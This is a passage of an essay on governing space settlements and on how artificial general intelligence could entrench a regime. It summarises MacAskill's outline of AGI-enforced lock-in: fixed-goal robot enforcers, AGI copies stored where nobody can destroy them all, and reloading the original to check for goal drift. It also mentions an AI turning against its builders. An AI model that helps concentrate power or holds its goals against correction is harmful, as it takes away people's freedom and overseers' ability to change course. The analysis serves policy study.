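His American evidence has a serious gap. He may be right that no state has lapsed into totalitarianism, but many southern states were authoritarian by the ordinary definition from about the 1890s to the 1960s. They kept most Black citizens from voting, and one party won nearly every election, even though the federal constitution guaranteed every state a republican form of government. Federal officials eventually enforced voting rights in the South, but they could travel there by road, and an off-world colony would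 be much harder to reach.

Crawford expects world government and space settlement to develop together over the next century or so, but a company or a single country could easily reach Mars before a world government exists. The federation would then have to take in a colony that already had rulers. Crawford also reports Cockell's darker suggestion that an authoritarian government on Earth might found a colony and lock in tyranny from the beginning.

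Federal membership would still be better for settlers than a founder's promise. It would give them a court and a legislature that the founder did not own, and other member states might object if one colony's rulers abused their people.

### Settlements as insurance against a global tyranny

There is also a case for keeping some settlements independent. If one regime ruled the whole Earth, people would have nowhere on the planet to flee and no free country to support them. A free Mars could preserve banned books, broadcast news to Earth and show that another way of life was possible. Forethought notes that competition between countries has been an important source of political change, and a world government would have no such competition.

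Suppose five settlements each have an independent 50% chance of staying free. The chance that at least one stays free is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. But the chance that at least one becomes a tyranny is also about 97%, and each settler still has only a 50% chance of living in a settlement that stays free. Having several settlements therefore makes it less likely that humanity loses freedom everywhere, but it helps people in a settlement that becomes a tyranny only if they can move to a free one.

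If the settlements shared a supplier, their chances of remaining free would not be independent. If there were a 30% chance that someone would capture the company supplying all five, and so control them all, the chance of at least one remaining free would fall to about 68%. Neither a colony that relied on cargo from Earth nor five company towns with the same owner would be insurance against whoever ruled Earth.

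Earth already has some insurance of this kind, because it has nearly 200 countries, about half of them democracies. A colony would add protection only against something powerful enough to overwhelm every free country but unable to reach Mars. A worldwide regime that could build rockets could probably reach Mars eventually, so the colony would need defences.

Deudney fears those defences because a colony strong enough to hold off a tyrant on Earth could also threaten a democratic Earth. Crawford's federation would reduce the risk of war, but if someone captured it, every member could lose its freedom. The choice between a common government and keeping at least one settlement outside it depends on whether interplanetary war or global dictatorship seems the greater danger. For the first few decades this choice would matter little, because no colony would be strong enough to start such a war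 or to survive without Earth.

### How AI could keep a regime in power

Rulers have usually lost control of the future eventually, because they die, their soldiers and officials desert them, or their successors come to want different things. In a 2025 essay for Forethought, William MacAskill argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at practically any mental task, could remove all three limits. He builds on *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which counts a feature of society as locked in once far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. By this definition, a dictatorship is locked in even if the dictator could restore freedom but almost certainly never will.

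The essay describes how a regime could make a constitution practically permanent:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to make enforcing it its goal.
2. It puts police and military robots under that AGI, or builds them to obey the constitution and stop anyone from making robots that don't.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that nobody can destroy them all.
4. It regularly reloads the original to check that newer versions have not changed their goals.

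MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution. Societies drift from their founders' intentions partly because judges reinterpret old words, but the original AGI would still give the founders' answer a thousand years later.

Robots with fixed goals would also prevent defection. A ruler with robot guards built to obey the constitution would not face a mutiny like the one against Governor Bligh unless somebody changed the software.

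Death might not end a regime either. A ruler could live much longer with advanced medicine, or train an AI to imitate his personality and judgement. The essay describes a hypothetical case in which Stalin fills the government, police and army with copies of himself. A regime could also design the AIs that made up most of its future population to approve of it. It would then have little need for secret police, because hardly anyone would want to rebel.

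A regime would not need all of this technology on its first day. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a regime that uses ten secure years to arrange twenty more, and those twenty to arrange another forty. Suppose its chance of losing power is 10% in the first period and halves in each period after that. Its chance of never losing power is

(1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.025) × … ≈ 81%.

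If a regime had a hypothetical 10% chance of falling in every period, it would almost certainly fall eventually. But even a short period of secure rule could matter if the rulers used it to lower the risk in the next. The long record of dictatorships falling would then be a poor guide to whether the regime would last, because none of those dictators could keep lowering the risk.

Using AGI to lock in a regime would require engineers to give it a goal and be sure it keeps it, which they cannot reliably do today. A flaw in the AGI's goals could turn it against the regime that built it. An outside power might also destroy the system, or the ruler might decide to change course. A democracy could use the same technology to enforce term limits and fair elections, which would be much less sinister, though people might still regret making today's rules permanent. MacAskill thinks events in the lifetimes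 of people now alive are reasonably likely to have extremely lasting effects, but he does not claim that lock-in is certain.

Automated rule does not require a colony, though a sealed one would be an easy place to try it, with few people to watch, sensors in every room and machines already controlling the doors. Forethought says that a single country could use the same methods within its own borders, and could make the result last if it became dominant or held on to a stable share of world power. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, examines the possibility that AGI could concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions, which would not depend on space settlement. Earth also has nearly all the factories, computers and money that such a regime would need. For at least the next few decades, someone trying to prevent permanent tyranny should therefore worry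 more about who controls advanced AI on Earth than about who governs an early Mars colony.
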